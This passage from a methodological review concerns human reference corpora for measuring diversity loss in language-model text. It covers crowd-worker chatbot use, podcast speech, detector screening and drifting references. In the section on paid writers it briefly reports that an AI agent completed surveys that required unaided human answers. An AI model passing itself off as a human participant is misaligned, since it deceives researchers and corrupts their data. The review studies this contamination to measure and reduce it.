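In practice the researcher must also estimate the year-to-year variation. If five years of data gave an estimate of 1 point, the 95 per cent range for 2026 would be 7.0 points either side of the prediction, and the researcher could not distinguish a model that scored 5 points below the projected human score from people. Two years of data give no estimate of the variation, because a line fits any two points exactly.

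The twenty-year window looks best only if the same linear trend held throughout and would have continued. The expansion of Common Crawl in 2017 would break that assumption for web text. Even if the fit is good, linear extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" as more years pass since ChatGPT's release, as Holzwarth and colleagues warn.

Lee measured the error by predicting years before ChatGPT, when any excess had to be false. With a line fitted to two years, the largest false excess for any word was between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points one year ahead, and 6.3 points four years ahead. Most of these errors came from very common words, whose shares can drift by several points without changing much in proportion. When Lee counted only words at least 1.5 times as common as expected, the largest error four years ahead fell to 2.2 points. The 2026 excess for "suggest" is 16.1 points, far above that.

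The fitting window and rule matter most when the effect is small. Using Kobak's rule, Lee estimated that at least 4.4 per cent of Korean abstracts in 2024 were AI-processed. Assuming no trend, so that each word kept its average share from 2018–2022, raised this lower bound to 7.5 per cent. By 2026 the two methods gave 16.8 and 19.5 per cent, a much smaller proportional difference.

The pandemic is a particular problem for projections from 2021 and 2022. Kobak and colleagues found that no word's share exceeded its expected value by more than 1 percentage point between 2013 and 2019, but the largest excess during the pandemic was 6 points. They could set the pandemic's excess words aside when looking for signs of AI, because nearly all named a subject, such as "lockdown", whereas the new excess words of 2024 were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives.

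That solution doesn't work for a diversity score, because the score combines all the words or subjects in a text. Suppose researchers normally spread their papers evenly over eight subjects, for an entropy of 3 bits. If the pandemic lowered this to 2.8 bits in 2021 and it recovered to 2.9 in 2022, a line through those two years would reach 3.1 bits in 2024. This is impossible, since eight subjects allow at most 3 bits, and it would make any model look narrower than it was.

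Kobak's rule never projects a fall, so it avoids exaggerating the rise of marker words but can exaggerate the loss of words that were already declining. The Korean verb for "look into" appeared in 7.2 per cent of abstracts in 2018, 6.5 per cent in 2022 and 1.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 share was 4.4 percentage points below Lee's downward trend line, but 5.2 points below the 2022 level, which Kobak's rule would use as the baseline.

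Projecting a rising trend forward can cause a larger error. The share for the verb meaning "carry out" rose from 6.0 per cent in 2018 to 8.8 per cent in 2022, so a straight-line projection gave 11.7 per cent for 2026. The observed share was 3.6 per cent, which is 8.1 points below the projection but 5.2 points below the 2022 figure. The additional 2.9 points are a loss only if the verb would have kept spreading at the same pace.

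### Projecting a diversity score

Projecting the pre-2022 trend in diversity forward can correct a frozen reference for expected ageing without adding any text from after 2022. Suppose human writing scored 60 for diversity in 2022 and had been losing half a point a year, while a model scores 50 in 2026. The model is 10 points below the frozen reference but 8 points below the projected human score of 58.

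The correction is worth making only if it is larger than its likely error. In this example the correction is 2 points, but the projected score has a standard error of 2.2, given yearly variation of 1 point and a line fitted to 2018–2022. The researcher would do better to report both gaps than to present 8 as the corrected gap. A long, steady series such as CHI's would allow a more precise projection than five years of abstracts.

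Most projections so far have been of word counts, and few have been of diversity scores. Liu's analysis of Reddit is an exception that extended the earlier trend in mean pairwise cosine beyond December 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen came close to projecting diversity scores when they extended the earlier trend of every feature through 2023 and 2024, including the variation in sentence depth and the entropy of grammatical roles, such as subject and object, within an abstract. Across all features and fields, 174 of 304 averages differed significantly from their projections.

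Both of those scores, like MTLD in the CHI study, measure variety within a single text, so they cannot show whether abstracts are becoming more alike. Detecting that would require projecting the trend in a measure that compares abstracts with one another, such as mean pairwise cosine, with length held constant.

Some studies already have suitable yearly data. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, sampled 10,000 preprint abstracts from each of 40 periods between 2014 and 2023. They found that word choice had been getting simpler, but that average word length and lexical density (the proportion of words that carry content) rose after ChatGPT's release. When a trend reverses like this, the change is larger when measured against a projection than against the last year before the reversal. Anyone projecting such a series could first test the method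 as Lee did, by fitting a line to 2014–2018 and predicting 2022. If that prediction missed by 3 points, a 2-point gap in 2026 would be weak evidence of a real change.

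## Collecting new human text after 2022: crowd workers, speech and screened pages

Researchers who need current human language can pay people to write, record people talking, or collect recent web pages and remove those that a detector flags as AI-generated. But paid writers may use chatbots, speakers may have picked up words from chatbots, and detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text.

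### Paid writers

Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, were using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human summaries of the same abstracts, which an earlier study had collected before ChatGPT existed. They then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It labelled 21 (46 per cent) as AI text at a probability threshold of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) at a threshold of 98 per cent. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent range for the lower figure is wide, from 20 to 45 per cent.

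Keystroke records gave the classifier some support. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter threshold.

In newer measurements, suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open question. On Prolific, a platform built for researchers, 8 per cent of 50 participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 83.7 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

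A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar figure for Prolific. Between May and July 2025, about 9 per cent of 928 participants pasted their answers or pressed too few keys to have typed them. The drop from a third or more in 2023 can't be read as a trend because the tasks differed. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, while writing a short opinion takes little effort. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* still puts reported use at nearly one third for crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

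Xu and Malkin's data allow a rough estimate of how much AI-written answers distort a reference. Flagged answers had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the others. If the model under test wrote like the flagged answers, the true gap between model and human text would be 0.188. By the mixture formula, an AI share of 8 per cent in the reference would shrink the measured gap by at most 7 per cent, and a share of 83.7 per cent would shrink it by up to 82 per cent. Differences in length may have inflated the 0.188 figure, since the median flagged answer had 31 words and the median unflagged answer had 12.

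### What prevention achieved

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the summary task to 720 Prolific workers under nine sets of conditions. They estimated that 27.6 per cent of summaries came from a model when there were no restrictions, 24.0 per cent when workers were directly asked not to use one, 24.1 per cent when pasting was blocked, and 15.8 per cent when both measures were used.

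The request also changed what people wrote themselves. Among summaries that the classifier labelled human, those from workers who had received the direct request kept 6.2 per cent fewer of the abstract's key terms. A reference corpus collected under such a request may differ from ordinary human writing even if every worker complies.

Blocking paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk in 2025. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used a model, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data were missing from 13.7 per cent of responses, probably because participants had disabled the recording script. On Prolific, 4 of 50 were flagged without a polite request and none of 50 with one, a difference small enough to be chance.

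Keystroke records can reveal some of the remaining AI text. The Survey Data Quality Lab, which tracks online survey platforms, counts an answer as typed if it involved at least one keystroke, no pasting and no sudden jump of more than 50 characters. A separate check requires a median gap of more than 75 milliseconds between keystrokes. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer off a phone and types it in would pass both checks.

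AI agents that fill in whole surveys are a newer risk. When Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026, Google's refused every survey and Anthropic's refused every survey that asked for unaided human answers, but Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 such surveys. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms detected agents in at most 1 per cent of cases outside Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result. Bradley also reports that real agents matched or outscored people on nearly every quality measure, so some could have gone unnoticed.

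One video test separates people from AI agents well. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited through Prolific, 98 per cent of Prolific participants passed it, compared with only 17 per cent of agents. The test comes from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026), which recommends recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting back only the participants who gave good data. This selection should make the text more reliably human, but people chosen for careful answers may write less variedly than the public.

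Supervised writing offers the most control. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings or the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. One collection, AITDNA, already records each model's contribution. Visokay and colleagues used it to test detectors, and they describe 353 English texts by recruited authors, 95 written unaided and 258 co-written with a model. The 95 unaided texts are enough to check a detector but far too few for a tail measure.

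Many researchers have no such safeguards. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI answers, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without labelling them or treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer the survey.

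### Speech

Nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation, so unscripted speech is almost free of direct contamination. It can still show indirect influence, which is much harder to isolate in writing. For instance, the rise in AI-associated words that Juzek found in news could come from journalists' own word choices or from pasted text.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, with data that now run to April 2026. They kept episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges, then removed scripted ones using an audio classifier that was about 90 per cent accurate. To find words that chatbots use more than people do, they had GPT models edit older human texts and scored each word by how much more common it became.

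For each preferred word, they then built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the preferred word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the average estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. If the estimate for "delve" is 2.0 per cent of episodes and the word appears in 2.9 per cent, the excess is 45 per cent. Like a trend line, the control is a projection, but it uses the frequencies of other words after 2022 instead of assuming that an old trend continued.

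Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44 per cent more frequent than its control in science and technology podcasts (95 per cent range 22 to 63). It was about 30 per cent more frequent than its control in education and business podcasts, and 7 per cent less frequent in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common, but only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls could be distinguished from chance. A collection of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube showed a similar pattern, but many of those speakers may have been reading from scripts.

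"Delve" did not stay popular, as in scientific abstracts. In the last six months of data, it was 15 per cent below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls. Even a reference corpus made entirely of recorded speech therefore ages quickly, and its chatbot vocabulary would differ between early 2024 and 2026.

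A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar pattern in 22.1 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common (five significantly) and six became less common (two significantly). "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, while "crucial" fell from 19.1 to 14.4. The average weighted rise was about 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for synonyms of the same words.

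Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in both periods, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21 per cent of the words before 2022 and 31 per cent afterwards, so one host's guests may account for part of the change. They are less likely to explain all of it, because the frequency of the target words' synonyms stayed flat. Unlike Yakura and colleagues' design, this one also cannot show whether the target words were already becoming more common before 2022.

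### Does influenced speech belong in the baseline?

A recording can establish who spoke, but not whether the speaker picked up their words from a chatbot. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

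One position is that such speech belongs in the baseline because it is how people now talk. People have always picked up words from one another, and Yakura and colleagues describe chatbots' effect on speech as similar in size to the effect people have on each other in conversation. Excluding such speech would also be impractical, because someone who never uses a chatbot can still learn "showcase" from a colleague who does, and people without even indirect contact would be unusual in other ways.

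The opposing view is that chatbots' influence on speech is part of the narrowing that researchers want to measure. If everyone came to talk exactly like a chatbot, a comparison with current speech would show no gap, even though the loss of diversity would be at its greatest. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point.

Current speech can be used to compare a model with its users, but measuring how chatbots have changed human language requires an estimate of how people would have spoken without them. So far, researchers have made such estimates for single words, but these estimates do not show whether speech has become less varied. For example, if people say "explore" 90 per cent of the time and "delve" 10 per cent, the entropy of their word choice is 0.47 bits. If the share of "delve" rises to 14.4 per cent, entropy rises to 0.59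 bits. People then sound more like a chatbot, even though their choice between the two words has become more varied. Yakura and colleagues also found that the words chatbots avoid did not become rarer in speech.

### What a detector leaves behind

The third approach is to screen recent web pages with a detector and keep those it does not flag. The AI share of what remains is

c · (1 − sensitivity) / [c · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − c) · specificity]

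About 240 of every 1,000 pages in the August 2026 crawl contain AI text. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would miss 24 of them and keep about 752 of the 760 human pages. The screened reference would then have 776 pages, of which 3.1 per cent contain AI text. For pages published since ChatGPT's release, where the AI share is nearer 35 per cent, the same detector would leave a screened reference in which 5.2 per cent of pages contain AI text.

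A sensitivity of 0.90 is optimistic for some models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram on AI rewrites of scientific abstracts from 2009–2018, using 400 rewrites by each of 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026. Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8 per cent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The table applies these and other sensitivities to a crawl with 24 per cent AI pages, assuming a specificity of 0.99. The last column shows how a true gap of 20 points would change if the remaining AI text scored the same as the model under test.

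| Sensitivity | Where the figure comes from | AI share after screening (%) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.20 | Pangram on Muse-Glimmer rewrites | 20.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.36 | Open Pangram on non-English test texts | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| 0.72 | Open Pangram on English test texts | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.90 | Assumed | 3.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.935 | Pangram on GPT-5 rewrites | 2.0 | 19.6 |

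Detectors go out of date, as frozen references do. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. One trained only on rewrites by OpenAI's models before GPT-5 caught 26.6 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites. Another, trained only on GPT-4's rewrites, caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by any model from GPT-5 onwards. If writers switched to a model whose text the detector misses, a reference updated every year with text screened by that detector would take in more AI text, as an unscreened one does.

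Newer detectors do not solve the problem for a corpus, because a corpus contains text from many generations of models. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. Running all 23 detectors together caught at least 98.6 per cent of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

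These errors also limit what researchers can conclude when a detector flags nothing. For *Generative Gap Filling*, Pangram 3.3.2 labelled all 456 comments from participants as human. If it detected 93.5 per cent of AI comments, an AI share above 0.7 per cent is unlikely, but if it detected only 20 per cent, the share could be as high as 3.2 per cent. Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026, so nobody can now rerun it to check. Researchers who screen a reference should therefore keep the unscreened text and every score.

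### Human text that a detector discards

A detector may wrongly flag human text most often when it resembles a model's writing. Discarding that text can make the reference look more varied than human writing really is. Suppose 90 per cent of human texts score 102 for variety and the other 10 per cent, which read like AI text, score 82, for an average of 100. If the detector discards half of the second group, the human average rises to 100.9. A model that scores 80 then appears 20.9 points below people instead of 20.

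This error and the AI text left behind can cancel out. If 24 per cent of the original pages were AI text scoring 80 and the detector caught 90 per cent of it, the screened reference would score 100.3. The gap would look nearly correct, although the corpus would still contain AI pages and be missing one in twenty of the human texts.

False alarms can also remove a larger share of some groups' pages than others'. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Suppose second-language writers produce 20 per cent of human pages, and a detector wrongly flags 20 per cent of theirs but 1 per cent of everyone else's. Removing the flagged pages reduces their share to 16.8 per cent. The reference's average MTLD then rises if these writers use a smaller English vocabulary, and its range of topics may shrink if they write about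 different subjects.

Pangram, the best current detector, looks much safer on this point. It wrongly flagged only 1 of the 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. But all the abstracts came from *PNAS*, a leading journal, and had passed through its editorial process, so the test is weak evidence about unedited second-language writing.

Open Pangram's false alarms were far more uneven. It flagged old pages that combined English with another language much more often than English-only pages. In the August 2026 crawl, screening at these error rates would reduce mixed pages from 45 to 38 per cent of the human pages containing English. Visokay and colleagues suspect that site templates trigger many of the false alarms, because the alarms cluster within domains, but the loss of mixed pages would distort the reference whatever the cause.

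Detectors also miss more AI text in some fields than in others. Pangram missed 45.2 per cent of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5 per cent in the social sciences. If AI text made up 24 per cent of both fields before screening, it would still make up about 12 per cent of the health sciences text and 8 per cent of the social sciences text afterwards. A model could then seem closer to human variety in the health sciences only because the detector works less well there.

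Screening by eye has similar problems. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI answers, 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style to spot them. Screening on style is likely to exclude people who picked up their style from chatbots, so the resulting reference corpus would represent neither how people write now nor how they wrote before 2022.

### Labels and writing records

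Labelling text when a model generates it could reduce reliance on detectors. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to generated content and hidden labels to its files. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Either date is too late for the requirement to cover most of the AI text published since 2022.

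The European duty also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's text. Text edited with these tools does not have to be marked, though a corpus compiler may count it as direct contamination. Content credentials, a technical standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited, suit images and video better than prose, because copying words from a chat window into a web page normally loses the record.

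Partial labelling would still reduce contamination. If labels survived on half of the AI pages in the August 2026 crawl and a detector caught 72 per cent of the rest, 4.3 per cent of the screened reference would be AI text, compared with 8.2 per cent without labels. But an unlabelled page could still be AI text, since labels can be lost and some models may never add them.

For a human reference, a record of the writing process is more useful than a detector's result on the finished text. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing environment that logs how a document develops and what AI contributes. Unlike a detector, such a log can distinguish a human draft that a model polished from a model's draft that a person edited. The log cannot rule out copying by hand from another screen, so the most secure new references will still need some supervision, as well as the writers' consent to being watched.

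## Comparing successive models: fixed and updated references together

Both models and human writing may change between model releases. A study of successive models therefore needs a human reference for each release date, but few recent studies have these. Some of the best known contain no human text, and others rely on text more than twenty years old.

### The human text in recent studies

In one of the earliest studies, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback) or without a model. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than the unaided ones, but those written with GPT-3 were not. Ageing cannot explain this result, because the unaided essays used as the reference came from the same experiment.

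In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) also collected new human answers. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they gave three verbal creativity tasks to 22 models and to 102 people from Prolific. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The researchers screened out bots and used attention checks, but a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers can pass both. If some participants did this, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

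Older references avoid that problem but may be out of date. Roongta and colleagues compared models' emails with messages from the energy company Enron, mostly written around 2000. The Enron emails had an average MTLD of 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. If the vocabulary of emails had since grown as much as that of CHI papers did between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, people would now score about 121. The lowest-scoring model would then be 13 points below the human score instead of 6 above it.

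An old reference can still be useful if the gap between models and people is large enough. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a fruit, a tool and so on in one word. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the answers with the first items on lists that US students had written in about 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' trees and 31 per cent of the students'. The age of the lists could explain the whole average gap only if the share of people's most common answers had almost doubled since 2004. Researchers could check how fast such answers change by comparing the lists with an earlier version from 1969.

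Each model answered eight times and each student once, which could also affect the comparison. When Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer received 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the students'.

### Studies without human text

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different questions, which have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them.

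Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison between answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but models also wrote the comparison answers, which means any habit that all models share counts as normal.

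Comparing the models with people requires human answers to the same prompts. In 43 of the original study's models, 90.2 per cent of the metaphors for time mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody knows how many would do so if given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts in a pilot but discarded them because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

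Two studies of successive models also lack human text, and they partly disagree. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average cosine distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On other open-ended questions it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study did not control for answer length, so longer answers from newer models could explain part of the fall.

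*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures to compare models released from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models moved further apart on 14 of 21, though embeddings of whole answers still showed them converging. Neither study can establish whether the range of model writing is moving towards or away from the human range.

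For current models, Qiu and colleagues also calculated a score that uses random pairs of model answers as its reference:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

With embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.905. A score of 1 would mean that outputs from two different models differ no more than outputs from the same model. If each model became more repetitive and the distance within a model fell from 0.101 to 0.05, N would drop to 0.85 even though the distance between models had not changed. This happens because a reference made from model output changes when the models change. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison over time by reporting the distances between and within models separately.

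Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared tuned models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. They argue that this comparison understates narrowing, because a base model already offers less than the full range of human opinion. Other results support this. Fortier and colleagues found that base models converge on favourite answers when prompted in certain ways. When Parikh compared about six popular answers in each category, base models ranked the tuned models' favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. The base-model reference also changes with each generation, since newer base models train on a web that contains more AI text.

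The table lists the references in seven of these and similar studies.

| Study | Human reference | Date | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Unaided essays from the same experiment | By September 2023 | Essays written with InstructGPT less varied | Little from ageing |
| Wenger and Kenett | Answers from 102 people on Prolific | By January 2025 | Models more alike than people | Gap too small if people pasted AI answers |
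| Roongta and colleagues | Enron emails | About 2000 | Models' vocabulary more varied | Narrowing understated if emails have become more varied |
| Parikh | US students' word lists | About 2004 | Models' answers more concentrated | Old, and limited to one social group |
| Gude and colleagues | Openings of *New York Times* articles | 2023–24 and 2025 | Newer models less varied, people about the same | Both collections could contain AI-edited text |
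| Jiang and colleagues | None | None | Different models give similar answers | Gap with people unknown |
| Patel and colleagues | None | None | Models grew more alike from 2023 to 2026 | Gap with people unknown |

### Two generations of models and two sets of news

Gude and colleagues came closest to giving each generation of models a human reference from its own time. They tested six models released before October 2023 and six newer ones, including GPT-4o. Each model received the headline of a *New York Times* article and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then wrote the rest of the paragraph. The older models were given articles published between October 2023 and January 2024, and the newer ones articles from February to May 2025, so each model was unlikely to have trained on the articles it was given.

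Gude and colleagues used a grammar program to label the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word, such as a verb that needs two complements. They measured variety by calculating the entropy of the labels. People used more varied constructions than any model, and the newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones. The older models used more varied grammatical types of word than people did, but the newer models used less varied types than people.

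The newspaper's scores barely changed, so nearly all of this change came from the models. The researchers needed both human collections to know that either one alone would have led to the same conclusion.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of a newer generation, because the older models were base models that continued the text, while the newer ones had been tuned to follow instructions and received a detailed prompt. The newer models also wrote longer sentences, averaging 22 to 29 tokens compared with 18 to 20 for the older ones. Testing the base versions of the newer models with the old prompts would help separate these causes.

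Both human collections also postdate ChatGPT's release, the first by ten months and the second by more than two years. Their similarity is evidence that the newspaper's writing was stable between those dates, but it could have changed before the first collection. The newspaper's opening paragraphs from 2021 would provide the missing frozen reference.

### Why the years should match

A frozen reference often combines text from many years, which can make people look more varied than they are at any one time. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual authors' writing changes over time. They collected 6,086 texts by 412 people: scientific abstracts and Reddit posts from 2020 to 2024, and news articles from 2012 to 2022. For each text, three models wrote counterparts on the same topic and of similar length.

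Cao and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each author's texts for every year, then added up the distances from one year's average to the next. They did the same for the matching model texts. Between 75 and 85 per cent of authors moved further in meaning than their model counterparts, depending on the model, but only 20 to 33 per cent moved further in vocabulary. Giving the models summaries of what they had written for earlier years made little difference to the results for meaning.

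Part of this movement may be ordinary variety between texts instead of change over time. If v is the average squared distance of an author's texts from the year's average, and the author wrote n texts in each year, then

expected squared distance between years = (real change)² + 2v/n

The abstracts came from 100 authors, with one text per author per year for five years, so n was 1. Suppose v is 0.6 for a person and 0.4 for a model, and neither changes over time. The typical distance between years would still be 1.10 for the person and 0.89 for the model. Shuffling each author's texts among the years would test whether the measured distances arise in this way. If the distances stayed the same, they would reflect how varied each author's texts are rather than a change in their writing.

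The abstracts and Reddit posts also cover two years after ChatGPT's release. If some authors used chatbots in those years, the study may have underestimated how much unaided writing changes.

Changes between years matter because a researcher usually samples a model's output at one date. For a reference with equal numbers of texts from K years, the mean cosine is approximately

pooled cosine = (1/K) · same-year cosine + (1 − 1/K) · different-year cosine

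Suppose pairs of human texts have a mean cosine similarity of 0.10 when both come from the same year and 0.08 when they come from different years. A reference pooled over ten years then has a mean of 0.082. If a model's texts score 0.12, the gap is 0.038 against the pooled reference but only 0.020 against text from a single year. Almost half of the apparent narrowing comes from mixing years in the reference.

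Researchers can avoid this by calculating the human score separately for each year and averaging the results. To compare a model with current writing, they should use human text from the year they sampled the model. Prompts also matter, because a model that continues openings from old stories can pick up subjects and styles from many periods, while one that writes new stories from a general prompt is less likely to.

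### When the yardstick moves

The measuring process can also change between releases. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a clear case of this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

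For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often both early and late in the period, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The most likely explanation is that people became harder to please. The rise was still 1.63 points per month when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points for easy English prompts. It also appeared when they followed the same voters, identified by network address. When voters picked a winner during 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before, so their standards had changed more than their preferences.

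Chen and colleagues then tested whether unchanged models could serve as a fixed reference. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it:

corrected change = change in the model's own pairs − change in other unchanged pairs

Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models seemed to have become significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

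The subtraction removes whatever the unchanged models have in common. If people began asking questions that all older models handled badly, and the researchers' controls missed this, the correction would count it as a change in the voters. Chen and colleagues note that a stricter test would have people judge the same saved prompts and answers at each date.

Across the whole site, 19.4 per cent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. But according to the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. The raw share of "both are bad" votes did not show this improvement.

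Diversity ratings can drift in the same way. Suppose readers rate the variety of an old model's essays at 5.4 out of 10 in 2024 and a new model's at 5.0 in 2026. On both dates they also rate a fixed set of essays, whose score drops from 6.0 to 5.5. Since those essays have not changed, the readers must have become half a point stricter. The new model would have scored about 5.5 by the old standard, so its essays are slightly more varied than the old model's.

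When software calculates the scores, researchers can run the same version on all the saved text, including the same version of any encoder, which companies may update or withdraw. In Parikh's study, each model's score depended on the answers of all the others, so it could change when their answers changed. Parikh therefore compared the answers that 41 models gave in July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The two sets differed by 0.031 bits per category, only slightly more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same answers.

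Rescoring a fixed set corrects for changes in raters or software, but not for changes in human writing. Essays from 2021 show how people wrote in 2021, even if they were rated recently, so a current human reference needs new text.

### Climate normals and growth charts

Other fields have long used fixed and updated references together. The World Meteorological Organization recalculates its standard climate averages every ten years from the latest 30-year period, now 1991–2020. It also keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for assessing long-term climate change.

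The two averages are useful for different comparisons. Suppose July temperatures at a weather station averaged 16.0°C in 1961–1990 and 17.0°C in 1991–2020, and this July averaged 17.4°C. This July was 0.4°C warmer than people there are now used to and 1.4°C warmer than the older climate. The 1.0°C difference between those two figures is the change between the reference periods.

The US growth charts of 2000 were more selective. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based them on national surveys from 1963 to 1994, but left out the latest survey's weights for children aged six and over while keeping its heights. More of those children were heavy than in earlier surveys, and including their weights would have made a higher weight look normal.

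In the charts, obesity means a body mass index at or above the 95th percentile of the reference children. By 2017–2020, about 20 per cent of US children and teenagers met this definition. If the agency had recalculated the percentiles from current children each time, the figure would always have been about 5 per cent.

A language reference could be selective too. Researchers could add new words such as "ChatGPT" to an old frequency list while keeping the share of rare words in 2021 text as the standard for variety. But the growth charts rest on a medical judgement that rising obesity is harmful. Researchers have no similar agreement about which changes in writing are losses, so those who leave out new text need to explain why.

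### A combined procedure

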